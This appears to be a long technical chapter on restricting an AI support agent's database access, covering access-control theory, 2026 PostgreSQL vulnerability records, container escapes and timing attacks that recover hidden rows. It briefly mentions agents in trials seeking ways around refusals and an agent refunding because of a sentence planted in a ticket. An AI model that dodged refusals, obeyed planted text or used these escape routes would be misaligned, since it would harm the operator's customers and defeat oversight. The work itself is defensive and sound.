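An auditor who reads the current grants also wants to know how those grants could change. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm could answer this for any system. In their model, users change the access matrix through commands. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects. A starting matrix is "safe" for a right *r* if no sequence of commands can put *r* into a cell that lacked it. Because an owner can always give rights away, the auditor first removes trusted users from the matrix and then asks what the remaining users could do.

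Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system. Their proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each cell becomes a user who holds a right that stands for the cell's symbol. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each move becomes a command that swaps a few rights, and when the machine moves past the last cell, a command creates a new user. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that decided safety for every system could therefore also decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, a problem mathematicians already knew no algorithm could solve.

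If nobody can create users or objects, an algorithm can decide safety, but the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, though they considered such systems too limited to be interesting. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected an error in that proof, which had wrongly ignored commands that delete things. They also upheld the original paper's main result and extended it to several other definitions of safety.

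Harrison and colleagues warned that their theorem should not discourage people who verify particular systems, which can be simple. Tripunitara and Li give an example with a user, a file and a command that grants the right to read. The command works only for someone who already holds that right, and since nobody holds it at the start, nobody can ever gain it.

A similar argument applies to the support agent, which holds no privilege with the grant option, owns none of the shop's tables, and can't switch to a role that does either. So no GRANT it sends can add an entry for those tables to the matrix, whatever statements it runs first. Once the trusted administrators are removed from the matrix, the auditor can look up the answer there.

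Two design choices would remove this simplicity. If a definer-rights function granted privileges, the agent could change the matrix by calling it. If a row-level policy looked up each role's region in a table that the agent can update, the agent could widen its own access with an ordinary change to data. The shop avoids both because its refund function only changes a refund and its policies name the region directly.

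### Filtering an answer or refusing the question

A query may cover data that its sender is not allowed to see. *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control* (Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues, 2004) studied how the database itself can control access to individual rows, since leaving this to application code has many drawbacks. *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model* (Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues) explains the two approaches that came out of this work. In the Truman model, named after the film whose hero unknowingly lives on a television set, the system silently changes the query so that it covers only permitted data. In the Non-Truman model, the system either answers the query as written or rejects it.

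In their example, a student named Alice may see only her own grades and asks for the highest grade in her database course. A Truman system returns Alice's own best grade, so she might conclude that she is top of the class, whereas a Non-Truman system refuses to answer.

PostgreSQL refuses the support agent's query for card numbers but silently filters tickets by region. Suppose 40 southern customers have reported failed card payments and no northern customer has. If a northern customer asks whether there is a known problem, the agent finds no such tickets and may reply that nobody else has reported one. That answer would be false, even though the engine protected every southern ticket. A refusal would at least have indicated to the agent that it lacked the data to answer.

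Refusal has its own drawbacks. A refused agent may look for a way around the refusal, as some did in the trials by Kaya and colleagues. It is also hard to decide which queries to refuse. Zhang and Mendelzon's *Authorization Views and Conditional Query Containment* describes the usual test, in which a query is valid if the system can rewrite it using only views that the user may read. A user who may read only northern tickets can therefore count those tickets but not all tickets. A looser version requires the original and rewritten queries to agree only in databases where those views would have their present contents. Kanza and colleagues note that no algorithm can always settle such questions, and that even solvable cases can take a very long time.

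PostgreSQL has a setting that raises an error instead of filtering rows, which avoids this problem but is crude. It rejects any query on a table to which a row-level policy applies, even a count limited to northern tickets, which the agent is entitled to know. For most agents, it is probably better to filter the rows and state plainly what the account can see. The agent's instructions could include a statement that it sees only northern tickets, and a view named `north_tickets_only` would repeat the point whenever the agent used it.

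### A proof against an attacker who can write

Most of this theory assumes that an attacker only reads data. *Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2015) considers an attacker who can also insert and delete rows, grant and revoke privileges, and create views and triggers. This attacker knows the tables' structure, the access policy and the definition of every trigger, and draws conclusions from query results and error messages. The model excludes collusion between users, although the researchers say they could add it. It also excludes how long queries take, which other researchers have used to infer hidden data.

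The guarantee has two parts. Database integrity means that the policy authorises every change that takes place. Data confidentiality is subtler. Let *h* be the history of the database so far, and write *h* ≅<sub>u</sub> *h*′ if user *u* cannot tell *h* from another possible history *h*′, given the commands *u* sent, their results and the data *u* may read. Let φ be a fact that *u* infers, such as "ticket 731 exists". The inference is secure if

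φ has the same truth value at the end of every *h*′ with *h* ≅<sub>u</sub> *h*′

In other words, *u* may learn only what permitted information already determines. The database provides confidentiality if every inference the attacker can draw is secure.

Guarnieri and colleagues tested six engines by hand against five attacks, and none of the engines provided both guarantees. Two attacks revealed hidden data in all six. In one, a duplicate-key error revealed that a hidden row existed. In the other, a trigger read a hidden table and then changed a visible one, which revealed what it had read. The other three attacks made unauthorised changes. PostgreSQL allowed all three, so it failed all five tests. Each of the other engines either resisted at least one of the three or lacked the features it required, and Oracle did best overall.

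One of these failures concerned revocation. In four engines, a grant on a view stopped working when the view's owner lost access to the underlying table, but worked again when the owner regained access, even without the right to share that access. The rules Griffiths and Wade wrote in 1976 would have prevented this by deleting the view.

The tests used PostgreSQL 9.3, Oracle 11g and other versions that are more than a decade old, so they can't show how current releases behave. But some of the causes are deliberate features, and the PostgreSQL manual still includes its warning about triggers. The support agent avoids most of the danger because it can't create triggers or views or pass on privileges. It can still insert rows and read error messages, so the shop should avoid keys whose duplicates would reveal a hidden record, and keep the results of sensitive triggers in tables that the agent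 can't read.

Guarnieri and colleagues also built a mechanism that provides both guarantees and proved that it does. Before each command, it works out what the user could learn from success, from an error or from a trigger. For each such fact φ it computes two approximations from permitted data alone. The first, φ<sup>⊤</sup>, is true only if φ is certainly true, and the second, φ<sup>⊥</sup>, is false only if φ is certainly false. The mechanism refuses the command when

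¬φ<sup>⊤</sup> ∧ φ<sup>⊥</sup>

is true, which means that the permitted data leave φ open and the command might settle it. The caution has a price, since the mechanism rejects some harmless commands. No algorithm could avoid this entirely, because deciding exactly which inferences are secure is another undecidable problem.

A prototype implements the mechanism in Java on top of PostgreSQL. In tests on two examples with between 1,000 and 100,000 rows, the checks took less than a second even at the largest size, and in one example the confidentiality check took about as long as the user's query. The prototype handles only the central parts of SQL, so these results show that strong guarantees are practical in simple cases, but not that a production engine could offer them for all of SQL.

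### When every step is permitted

Even a perfect mechanism of this kind controls only what the agent learns and changes. In 1973 Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to let a program work on private data and be sure that it will not pass the data on. A program can leak data by writing a file or sending a message. It can also leak data less obviously, for example by encoding it in the bill for its services or by slowing the machine down in a pattern that another program can detect.

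Grants don't stop authorised users from copying data to a place where unauthorised users can read it, a case that Griffiths and Wade explicitly exclude. The support agent may read a northern customer's ticket and write a draft to another northern customer, and no combination of SELECT and INSERT privileges can allow both while preventing it from carrying text from the ticket to the draft. A container without a network connection is better because it closes many outlets at once, but the shop's agent still needs at least the outlet through which its drafts leave.

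Other systems track how data moves. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which labels an agent's tools and data sources, records how information flows between them, and blocks forbidden paths or asks the user. SEAgent stopped every attack in the paper's benchmarks, but someone still has to choose the labels and write the rules, and the design assumes that the tools are trustworthy.

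In 1988, Norm Hardy described a different limit using the example of a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging output, and one of them named the billing file in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

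An agent can be confused by any text it reads. Ji and colleagues write *T*<sub>q</sub> for the smallest set of actions needed to carry out a user's request *q*, and count every action outside that set as an escalation of privilege. Let *A*<sub>r</sub> be the set of actions that the database allows role *r*. The engine will then permit every action in

*A*<sub>r</sub> \ *T*<sub>q</sub>

which contains everything the role may do that the request does not require. The engine can't test for *T*<sub>q</sub>, because the request never reaches it.

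Suppose the agent refunds 35 pounds on order 118. It may do so because the parcel arrived broken, or because the model followed a sentence planted in a ticket. In both cases the database engine receives the same statement from the same role, and the tables hold the same data. A permission check that depends only on the statement, the role and the data must allow both refunds or refuse both, however well it is written. Deployed agents have misused granted privileges in this way.

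The shop can make *A*<sub>r</sub> smaller. Hardy's remedy was to attach authority to each request, so that a program acting for a user could use only the permissions that user had passed to it. The shop could similarly create a short-lived database account for each ticket, with access only to that customer's orders. A planted sentence could then misdirect refunds only on that customer's orders.

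## What vulnerability records show about databases, containers and virtual machines

The preceding sections assume that the database engine works as its manual describes. That assumption is reasonable because relational databases have enforced grants since the 1970s, and Willison calls PostgreSQL's permissions robust. But PostgreSQL is far too large for anyone to verify completely, and people found security flaws in it much faster in 2026 than in the years before.

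### Ninety-six flaws in four releases

PostgreSQL's developers normally publish fixes about every three months, and they give each security flaw a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue that most of the software industry shares. PostgreSQL (2026) fixed five flaws in February. PostgreSQL's May announcement (2026) covers 11 more, PostgreSQL's August announcement (2026) 28 and PostgreSQL's November announcement (2026) 52. Each flaw also has a severity score out of 10 and a rating for the privilege an attacker needs:

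| Release in 2026 | Flaws | Scored 8.8 | Needed no privilege | Needed an ordinary login | Needed high privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| May | 11 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| August | 28 | 14 | 6 | 18 | 4 |
| November | 52 | 32 | 5 | 44 | 3 |
| Total | 96 | 53 | 16 | 72 | 8 |

PostgreSQL's catalogue for version 15 and later lists seven flaws numbered in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and 96 numbered in 2026, almost 14 times as many. Earlier releases also fixed only a few flaws each. PostgreSQL fixed three in November 2020 (PostgreSQL, 2020), two in February 2021, and three in May 2021 (PostgreSQL, 2021). Severity scores have also risen, with 53 of the 96 flaws from 2026 scoring 8.8, compared with five of the 21 from 2023 to 2025.

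Of the 52 flaws PostgreSQL fixed in November, 41 affected every release line back to version 15, which came out in 2022, so most of them are old mistakes that nobody had reported. One was 22 years old, according to Le Monde Informatique's *PostgreSQL corrige 52 failles, dont une vieille de 22 ans* (2026). Long use had shown that grants work for ordinary queries, but it had not removed the errors that somebody could exploit with hostile ones.

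### What an ordinary login could obtain

Exploiting 72 of the 96 flaws required only an ordinary login, which an agent that writes its own SQL has. The record is therefore more worrying for agents than for most websites, whose visitors can only fill in values in queries that a programmer wrote.

Three of those 72 flaws are in client programs, such as the tool that makes backups. The other 69 are in the server or its optional modules. Grouped by PostgreSQL's descriptions and scores, they had these effects:

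| Effect | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Highest impact rating for secrecy, integrity and availability, usually because the attacker could run code on the server | 44 |
| Reading parts of the server's memory | 11 |
| Getting around a row-level policy or a view's conditions | 5 |
| Skipping a privilege check | 4 |
| Other effects, including one more case of code execution and one of adding data to arbitrary files | 5 |

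Only nine of the 69 vulnerabilities are clearly mistakes in the permission rules. Most of the rest are memory errors, in which the server reads or writes outside the space it set aside for a value, or type confusion, in which it treats one kind of value as another. *PostgreSQL security update fixes 52 vulnerabilities, ends support for PostgreSQL 14* (Pogorelec, 2026) places the November ones in text search, parallel queries, replication and other features that have little to do with permissions. They can still defeat the permissions because this code runs in the same process as the permission check. A database account may therefore fail to contain an agent even if its grants are exactly right.

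PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-16239* (2026) describes one of the serious flaws, which let an ordinary user run code as the operating system account that runs the database. The server lost track of the types of the values behind a cursor, a feature for fetching a query's results in parts. The August release fixed this by checking that the types agree. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14680* (2026) describes a flaw that lets "any user" do the same, through gaps in a rule that should have stopped SQL from reaching the server's internal data structures.

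That operating system account can read and write the files that hold every table. If the support agent took over the account, it could read card numbers and southern tickets regardless of any grant or policy. It could also run programs, so an agent that the shop had restricted to SQL would in effect have a shell.

### What an administrator could have prevented

The severity scores suggest that all 44 of the worst flaws were equally dangerous to the shop, but this comes partly from how the scores work. PostgreSQL uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, version 3. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system's authority, the score is

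6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)] + 8.22 × *V* × *K* × *P* × *U*

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. *C*, *I* and *A* stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 at its highest. *V* is 0.85 for an attack over a network and *K* is 0.77 for an attack without special difficulty. *U* is 0.85 if no other person has to do anything. *P* is the privilege required, and it has only three values: 0.85 for none, 0.62 for low and 0.27 for high.

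A flaw that gives complete control to an attacker with an ordinary login therefore scores 5.87 + 2.84 = 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8. If the attack requires a highly privileged login, the score is 7.2. The formula doesn't account for what an ordinary login is permitted to do. Only someone who can create database objects could exploit the flaw in PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-16238* (2026), yet it scores 8.8, the same as the cursor flaw that any user could exploit.

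This difference matters a good deal for the support agent. *CVE-2026-6460* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the most discussed flaw of November also required the right to create objects. After a column's type was changed, the server could read older rows as if they already had the new type. The support agent has no right to create objects in the shop's schema. The setup script also revoked its privilege to create temporary tables, which looked like tidiness at the time but leaves an attacker with fewer objects to use.

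Leaving out optional parts also helps. Eight of the 44 worst flaws are in PL/Perl or PL/Tcl, which are optional languages for stored routines, and one of the eight affected only 32-bit servers. Another seven are in contributed modules, such as one for encryption and one for comparing how words sound. An organization that installed none of these would have avoided 15 of the 44 flaws. It could also revoke the default permission to run short programs in PostgreSQL's built-in procedural language, which has some of the other flaws.

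Some flaws would have remained whatever the administrator did. The PostgreSQL project reports that one of the February flaws let any database user run code on the server with crafted text-handling queries, and the support agent has to send queries. The only general remedies are to install the fix quickly or to stop the agent from writing its own SQL. If its tool offered only a few fixed queries and the refund function, the agent could reach much less of the engine, but it would lose the flexibility that made SQL attractive.

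### When the permission rules were wrong

The smaller group of flaws, in the rules themselves, affects what an auditor can conclude from reading grants. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-14666* (2026) describes one in row-level security. The server can reuse its plan for a query to save time. The plan includes the row-level policies that applied when the server made it, and the server did not always discard it when an administrator changed a role's memberships or attributes. A user could keep reading or changing rows that the new rules forbade until something else cleared the plan or the connection closed.

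If the shop had temporarily added `agent_north` to a group that could see southern tickets and then removed it, the auditor would have seen the correct memberships in the catalogue while an open session was still using the old policy. PostgreSQL rated the flaw at only 4.2 because an attacker would have to tailor the attack to one application's pattern of changes. The August fix discards affected plans. Closing an agent's sessions after reducing its access would have prevented this flaw from having any effect, and is still a sensible habit.

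In November, the PostgreSQL project reported more flaws of this kind. One form of INSERT could read rows despite a row-level policy, and a clean-up command could remove restrictive policies from tables that the user did not own. When used on a view, the same form of INSERT could also update rows that the view's condition should have hidden. The manual had documented this behaviour, but the developers decided that it was "surely unexpected" and made the command fail instead.

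None of these flaws gave an attacker control of the whole server. But they affected the features that a container cannot provide, and they are hard to notice because the server returns a normal result. An operator could catch some of them by running a short set of forbidden queries under the agent's account after every upgrade.

### AI joined the search

Many people who looked for flaws in 2026 had help from AI. In May, PostgreSQL credited the security company Calif.io "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" for finding a flaw that could stall the server before login. Pettus (2026), in *Eleven CVEs Walk Into a Release*, thought this was the first time the project had partly credited a language model with discovering a PostgreSQL flaw.

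PostgreSQL named Claude, Anthropic or OpenAI in six of its 28 credits in August. Those six include credits for the cursor flaw and the gaps in the protection of internal data, two of the most serious flaws that month. PostgreSQL also named them for at least five of the November flaws. The total for the year is at least 12 of 96, and the true share is probably higher, since researchers who use a model don't have to mention it. It is unclear from the credits how much of the work the models did. Long-standing PostgreSQL developers also reported many flaws, and three of the five in February came from a hacking event called zeroday.cloud.

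PostgreSQL credited 17 people, teams and AI systems with reporting problems behind CVE-2026-6460, and 11 with reporting a memory error in the function that formats dates. When so many find a flaw within months, an attacker could presumably have found it too. But 19 of the 28 flaws fixed in the August release had only one credited finder. We would expect much more overlap if searchers had found nearly all the flaws, so this suggests that many remained. The November release fixed almost twice as many, which supports that reading.

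More searching finds more flaws, so a high count is partly a good sign. A PostgreSQL server with the November fixes is safer than it was in January, when it had nearly all of the flaws they correct and nobody had published them. But operators get this benefit only by upgrading, and attackers can study each fix as soon as it is public.

Upgrading carries its own risks. PostgreSQL's *Out-of-cycle release scheduled for February 26, 2026* (2026) explains that the fix for the February text-handling flaw broke a function that extracts part of a text, so the project planned an extra release two weeks later. In August the developers withheld version 18.5 because of another regression and released 18.6 instead. To fix CVE-2026-6460 fully, operators must rebuild extensions written in C, some of which need changes to their source code. An administrator can switch off the new check to keep an old extension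 working, but this removes some of the protection. Version 14 received its last fixes in November, so anyone who still runs it will get no official fixes for flaws found later.

### Features that leave the database by design

An account can also reach the operating system without exploiting a flaw. PostgreSQL can read and write files on the server, start other programs and load native code, because administrators need to import data and extend the engine. In 2019 somebody obtained a CVE number for PostgreSQL's ability to run a program while copying data. The project rejected the report because only superusers and accounts with a special role can do this. Its current policy likewise does not treat anything a superuser does as a vulnerability.

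An auditor therefore has to look for grants like these, which an agent's account should almost never have:

| Grant or attribute | What it gives the account |
|---|---|
| Superuser | Everything in the database, and native code on the server |
| Membership of `pg_execute_server_program` | Running programs as the server's operating system account |
| Membership of `pg_read_server_files` or `pg_write_server_files` | Reading or writing any file that this account can |
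| The REPLICATION attribute | Copying data from the whole server |
| EXECUTE on a function written in C or an "untrusted" language | Whatever the function's code allows |
| Access to a foreign server or a connection function | Requests to other databases, sent from the database server |

In PostgreSQL, an "untrusted" language is one that can reach outside the database, so only a superuser may write functions in it. Other users can still call such a function if a superuser allows it, and a carelessly written function could then open a file or a network connection for an agent. MySQL has a FILE privilege that covers files on the server, and SQL Server has a procedure that runs operating system commands, though Microsoft disables the procedure by default. An administrator can remove the danger in each case, but only if they know the feature exists.

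Features and flaws are not always easy to tell apart. Replication keeps a copy of a database up to date on another server. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2026-6471* (2026) explains that an account with the REPLICATION attribute could make the server load any file visible to the server as code. Someone whom the administrator had trusted to copy data could therefore take over the server. Arghire (2026), in *12-Year-Old PostgreSQL Vulnerability Enables Database, Server Takeover*, calls this "low-level replication access", while PostgreSQL's rating treats it as high privilege. PostgreSQL's rating seems fairer, since such an account can already copy all the data. Under either description, there is no reason to give a support agent's account this attribute, because the agent has no use for replication.

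The fix added a list of the plug-ins that the server may load for this purpose. Operators who use other plug-ins have to add them to the list after upgrading, and those plug-ins become part of the boundary.

The vulnerability record also leaves out most cases where a logged-in user overloads the server with a valid statement, because the PostgreSQL project does not usually count these as vulnerabilities. An agent could stall the shop's website with one enormous query, and the incident would not usually get a CVE number.

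### Cloud providers that let strangers in

Cloud companies have tested this boundary under harder conditions than the shop will face. They rent out PostgreSQL databases to strangers, many of whom expect nearly all of an administrator's powers. The companies can't make these customers superusers, because a superuser could take over the server. So they have modified the engine or added special roles to give customers some of a superuser's powers.

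In 2022 and 2023, the security company Wiz published several ways to bypass these protections. On Microsoft's Azure, its researchers gained extra privileges through changes Microsoft had made to PostgreSQL, and a separate mistake in how the service checked certificates then let them read other customers' databases. Google had relaxed a rule about who may change a table's owner, which let the researchers run code inside the container around their own database. At IBM, they found credentials that gave access to the systems IBM used to build its database service. On two Alibaba services, they moved from a database into its container and then reached other customers' data.

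The companies repaired these faults after Wiz reported them privately, so the cases don't show how the services behave now, but they suggest where database permissions are weakest. In the published cases, the trouble began with an exception the provider had made for convenience. An administrator makes the same sort of exception by giving an agent "almost superuser" access so that it can manage its own database. The support agent has three ordinary table grants, one function and a few policies, which leave much less to exploit.

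How far the researchers got after leaving the database also depended on the next barrier. At Google, the container and the virtual machine beneath it kept them from reaching other customers, while at Alibaba, resources shared between containers let them continue.

### Containers and virtual machines have the same trouble

The Linux kernel has far more CVEs than PostgreSQL, but the gap reflects how the two projects assign CVE numbers more than how secure the programs are. The kernel's developers have issued several thousand CVE numbers a year since 2024. They give one to almost any bug fix that could conceivably affect security, usually without a severity score, and much of the affected code drives hardware that a given server does not have. PostgreSQL's developers use a narrower definition of a vulnerability.

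Most container systems start containers with a small program called runc. In November 2025 its maintainers fixed three flaws in how it prepares a new container, any of which could let the container write to protected parts of the host's kernel interface and escape. To exploit them, an attacker needed some influence over how the container started, for example through a malicious image (the package of files from which a container starts). An agent that can build and start its own containers, as many coding agents do, would have that influence, while an agent inside one running container usually would not.

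In July 2025, Wiz found a similar weakness in NVIDIA's toolkit for giving containers access to graphics processors. A malicious image could exploit it to take full control of the host. The August 2025 flaw in Docker Desktop, which developers use on their own laptops, was simpler and perhaps more relevant to agents. It let any running container reach the interface that controls all the others without logging in. Upgrading fixed each of these problems.

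Hypervisors have a smaller attack surface, but they also have exploitable flaws. In March 2025 Broadcom fixed three VMware flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Someone with administrator rights inside a virtual machine could combine them to take over the host. In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich showed that a virtual machine could read secrets from part of the hypervisor's software on many AMD processors and some older Intel ones. The attack used a side channel in how the processor predicts a program's next steps. It leaked only about 32 bytes a second on one AMD generation, and Linux developers added a defence that slows systems only slightly.

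gVisor and Firecracker, which companies often choose for code from AI models, have had fewer published flaws. A gVisor flaw from 2025 let unprivileged users on a machine read files that should have been closed to them. One in Firecracker, which Amazon announced in January 2026, involved the helper program that sets up each virtual machine, and an attacker needed an account on the host to exploit it. An agent inside the virtual machine doesn't have one. That is encouraging, though short lists can also mean that fewer people have searched.

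Compared with these, the 2026 PostgreSQL record does not support the claim that a database engine is harder to break out of than a small virtual machine. An agent that can run any SQL it likes can attack a large amount of old C code in the engine, and dozens of errors in that code let a user with an ordinary login take complete control. Firecracker exposes a few simulated devices to the agent and is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors. The comparison with an ordinary container is closer, and the records can't show which is stronger. The engine and the kernel are both huge and have serious flaws, and the agent can reach much of the code in each directly.

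Severity scores don't help to compare databases with containers and virtual machines, because the scorers make different assumptions. PostgreSQL's developers score all their flaws as if the damage stayed within one system's authority. People who score container and virtual machine escapes often assume that the damage crosses into another system's authority, which changes the formula. A flaw that gives an ordinary user complete control scores 8.8 under the first assumption and 9.9 under the second. A shop that patches in order of score could therefore fix an escape from a container it hardly uses before a flaw in the database that holds its customers' card numbers.

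### One barrier inside another

A PostgreSQL server usually runs inside a container or a virtual machine, so treating databases and containers as alternatives is somewhat artificial. An agent that broke out of the database engine would be running code as the server's account, still inside the container or virtual machine, and would need another flaw to reach the host.

The second barrier would not protect the data, however. The files that hold every region's tickets are in the same container as the engine, because the engine needs them. One flaw in the engine is enough to expose them all, even with a perfect hypervisor around the server. The barrier can still prevent the agent from going on to the company's source code, its payment systems or the internet. For that, the shop has to give the database server its own container or virtual machine, keep unrelated passwords out of it, and block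 outgoing connections that the server does not need.

Running the agent in a container, as the booking business does, gives little protection against a flaw in the database engine, because the agent can send a hostile statement over the connection that the container permits.

A failure in the database engine would do less damage if the shop gave the support agent a separate server with only a copy of the northern tickets, because an agent that took over that server would find no card numbers. A small program with two fixed SQL statements could pass the agent's drafts and refunds to the live database, so the agent would never send its own SQL there.

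## Experiments on what row-level security leaks

Upgrading removes the flaws that PostgreSQL's developers fixed in 2026, but row-level security can still leak information about hidden rows when the engine works as intended. These leaks result from a choice the developers made for speed, and they have long been open about it. In 2012, when they were adding the `security_barrier` option for views, PostgreSQL developer rhaas (2012) wrote that it stops overt leaks but not every way to learn about hidden rows. Timing attacks, for example, use how long an answer takes to infer something the answer doesn't contain.

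### Searching first and filtering afterwards

If the support agent asks for the orders of customer 5012, the engine could test the policy on every row of `orders`, keep the northern ones, and look for the customer among them. Or it could find the customer's orders through an index, a sorted structure that leads straight to matching rows, and test the policy only on those. Both methods return the same answer. The first computes *Q*(*P*(*T*)), the intended meaning of row-level security, and the second computes *P*(*Q*(*T*)).

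The index is usually much faster, but the time it takes depends on rows the agent may not see. That time is roughly

time(*Q* on *T*) + time(*P* on *Q*(*T*))

An index search takes about the same time whether or not it finds anything, so the first term hardly varies. If customer 5012 does not exist, the engine has no rows to test and the second term is close to zero. If the customer exists in the southern region, the engine tests the policy on the southern orders, discards them, and returns the same empty answer slightly later, and this delay reveals that the customer exists.

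PostgreSQL could prevent this by always testing the policy first, but it would then often have to read the whole table. Dar, Hershcovitch and Morrison (2023), in *RLS Side Channels*, give the example of a single query that would take more than an hour because the table has 20 million rows and the policy takes 200 microseconds per row.

As a compromise, PostgreSQL lets leakproof operators, such as equality and "less than", run before the policy. These operators reveal nothing through errors or other visible side effects, but the leakproof label doesn't rule out leaks through timing. According to PostgreSQL's manual, if such leaks are a concern, it is "probably unwise to grant any access to the data at all". Few organizations could follow that advice, so it matters how much an attacker can learn from timing.

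### The first measurements

Dar and colleagues were the first to study this leak systematically. They rented PostgreSQL 13.7 and SQL Server 2019 databases from Amazon and filled them with 2 million invented patients and 10,000 doctors at five clinics. The policy let doctors see only patients at their own clinic. Users of OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system, had asked for this kind of restriction.

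Dar and colleagues logged in as a doctor and timed searches for patient numbers. In PostgreSQL, a search took 377 microseconds on average when the number did not exist and 890 when it belonged to a patient at another clinic. In SQL Server, the averages were 386 and 404. The researchers think the gap was smaller because SQL Server looks up the doctor's clinic while it searches for the patient, whereas PostgreSQL looks it up afterwards. With a slower policy that checked whether the doctor belonged to a group in a company directory, SQL Server took twice as long when the patient was hidden from the doctor as when the number did not exist.

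These differences were large enough to exploit in realistic conditions. Over 24 hours, while other programs put a changing load on the PostgreSQL server, the researchers were right 99.8 percent of the time about whether a patient number existed. From another data centre zone, up to 100 kilometres away, they were right 99.6 percent of the time. After finding a hidden patient, they could also learn the patient's age.

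Query times on PostgreSQL also revealed how many patients had a given age, because each matching row made the search take longer. This did not work on SQL Server, whose optimizer happened to apply the policy first for that query. The same policy can therefore leak in one query and not in another, depending on the optimizer's plan.

Dar and colleagues then changed PostgreSQL's source code to close the leak for unique values, such as patient numbers. When a search finds nothing, their version tests the policy on a neighbouring row anyway and discards the result. Searches for missing and hidden patients then took the same time to within 100 nanoseconds. Only unsuccessful searches became slower, so the server lost less than 10 percent of its throughput when such searches made up less than a tenth of all queries. With a slow policy and many unsuccessful searches, the loss was much larger.

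The fix doesn't extend to values that many rows share, because the engine would have to make every search as slow as a search for the most common value. Dar and colleagues recommend using row-level security only on unique keys where privacy matters a great deal. That would exclude most of what the support agent does, such as finding a customer's orders or listing open tickets. They also considered adding delays to queries, but this has high overhead, requires constantly estimating how long a typical query takes, and doesn't fully remove the leak.

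### From yes-or-no answers to whole records

*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) showed that even when a timing leak only confirms guesses, an attacker doesn't have to guess values one at a time. A single SQL query can test many values, so each answer can rule out many possibilities. KaiGai (2013), who did much of the early work on these protections, had argued that a related leak through uniqueness constraints was minor because an attacker would have to try every possible value, but that argument does not hold for timing.

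The experiments used PostgreSQL 18.1 with default settings on a server in Google's cloud. The table held one million synthetic patients from 10,000 clinics, and the attacking program connected over the network as a doctor who could only run SELECT. One version of the row-level security policy called a function that looked up the doctor's clinic in a second table, and the other read the clinic from a session setting. The accuracy below is the share of tests in which the program correctly determined whether a matching row existed. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

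| Load on the server | Lookup policy, one measurement | Lookup policy, eight measurements | Session policy, one measurement | Session policy, eight measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 100.0% | 100.0% | 72.7% | 95.6% |
| 50% | 99.5% | 99.99% | 57.1% | 71.9% |
| 95% | 96.4% | 99.99% | 50.5% | 60.2% |

The session policy leaks less because it takes less time to test, but an agent that writes its own SQL could change the setting.

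Distance gave little protection. Under the lookup policy, a single measurement was still correct 99.8 percent of the time when the program was about 3,000 kilometres from an otherwise idle server. Encrypting the disk made no difference, because the engine searches data already decrypted in memory.

Espiritu and Cash then recovered the hidden data in two stages. Finding 99.99 percent of the table's million identity numbers took two and a half hours and 40.4 million queries. Trying every possible number would have taken an estimated 70 hours. In a separate test, they rebuilt 100,000 records by matching identity numbers with postal codes and ages. This took about 1.2 hours and 14.3 million queries, and every record was correct. They started this test with the values in each column already known, so the 1.2 hours does not include finding them.

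The conditions favoured the attacker. The 185-megabyte database fitted in memory, the server had dedicated processors, and there was nothing between it and the program to disturb the timings. Timings would be harder to measure on a large, busy database that often reads from disk. Espiritu works at MongoDB, which sells a competing database, but the code is public and Dar and colleagues had already found the same basic leak.

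Search engines can also leak hidden data, through their ranking scores rather than through timing. Espiritu and Cash also tested Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, which rank documents using statistics that include hidden documents. In about six hours, they used the scores alone to recover every indexed word and every sequence of up to four words in 1,000 hidden emails.

The northern agent's policy is simpler than any of these, since it only compares the region with a fixed word. Dar and colleagues found that a policy nearly as simple added about 16 microseconds to a query, compared with 130 for one that queried a second table. The shop's leak is therefore probably hard to detect, although repeated measurements could make it easier, as could a search that matches many southern rows. Card numbers don't leak this way, because when a query mentions them, the engine rejects it before reading any rows.

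### An index that keeps customers apart

Espiritu and Cash closed the leak in their hospital database without changing PostgreSQL. They replaced each index on a patient attribute with one sorted first by clinic and then by that attribute. A search for an identity number can then examine only the index entries for the doctor's own clinic. They also moved the lookup of the doctor's clinic out of the function and into the policy itself.

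Making both changes reduced the timing test's accuracy to between 49 and 53 percent, which is no better than guessing, but making only one left it at 100 percent. The new index does not help if the clinic lookup remains inside a function, because the optimizer can't inspect the function and so doesn't limit the search to one clinic. If the policy is rewritten but the old indexes remain, the fastest search still covers every clinic's patients.

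The support agent's policies already state the region openly, so the shop needs only the new indexes, for example:

```sql
CREATE INDEX ON shop.orders (region, customer);
```

It should also remove any index on `customer` alone, which the optimizer might still choose. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command shows the optimizer's plan for a query, so an administrator can confirm that the search begins with the region. Espiritu and Cash used EXPLAIN for the same purpose.

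This fix suits policies that give each user one clearly labelled part of a table, but not policies with complicated conditions for each row. For example, if a doctor can see patients through referrals, shared appointments or emergency cover, no single column at the start of an index could represent all of those conditions. A table with many searchable columns would also need many such indexes, and queries would be slower for staff who are allowed to search all clinics.

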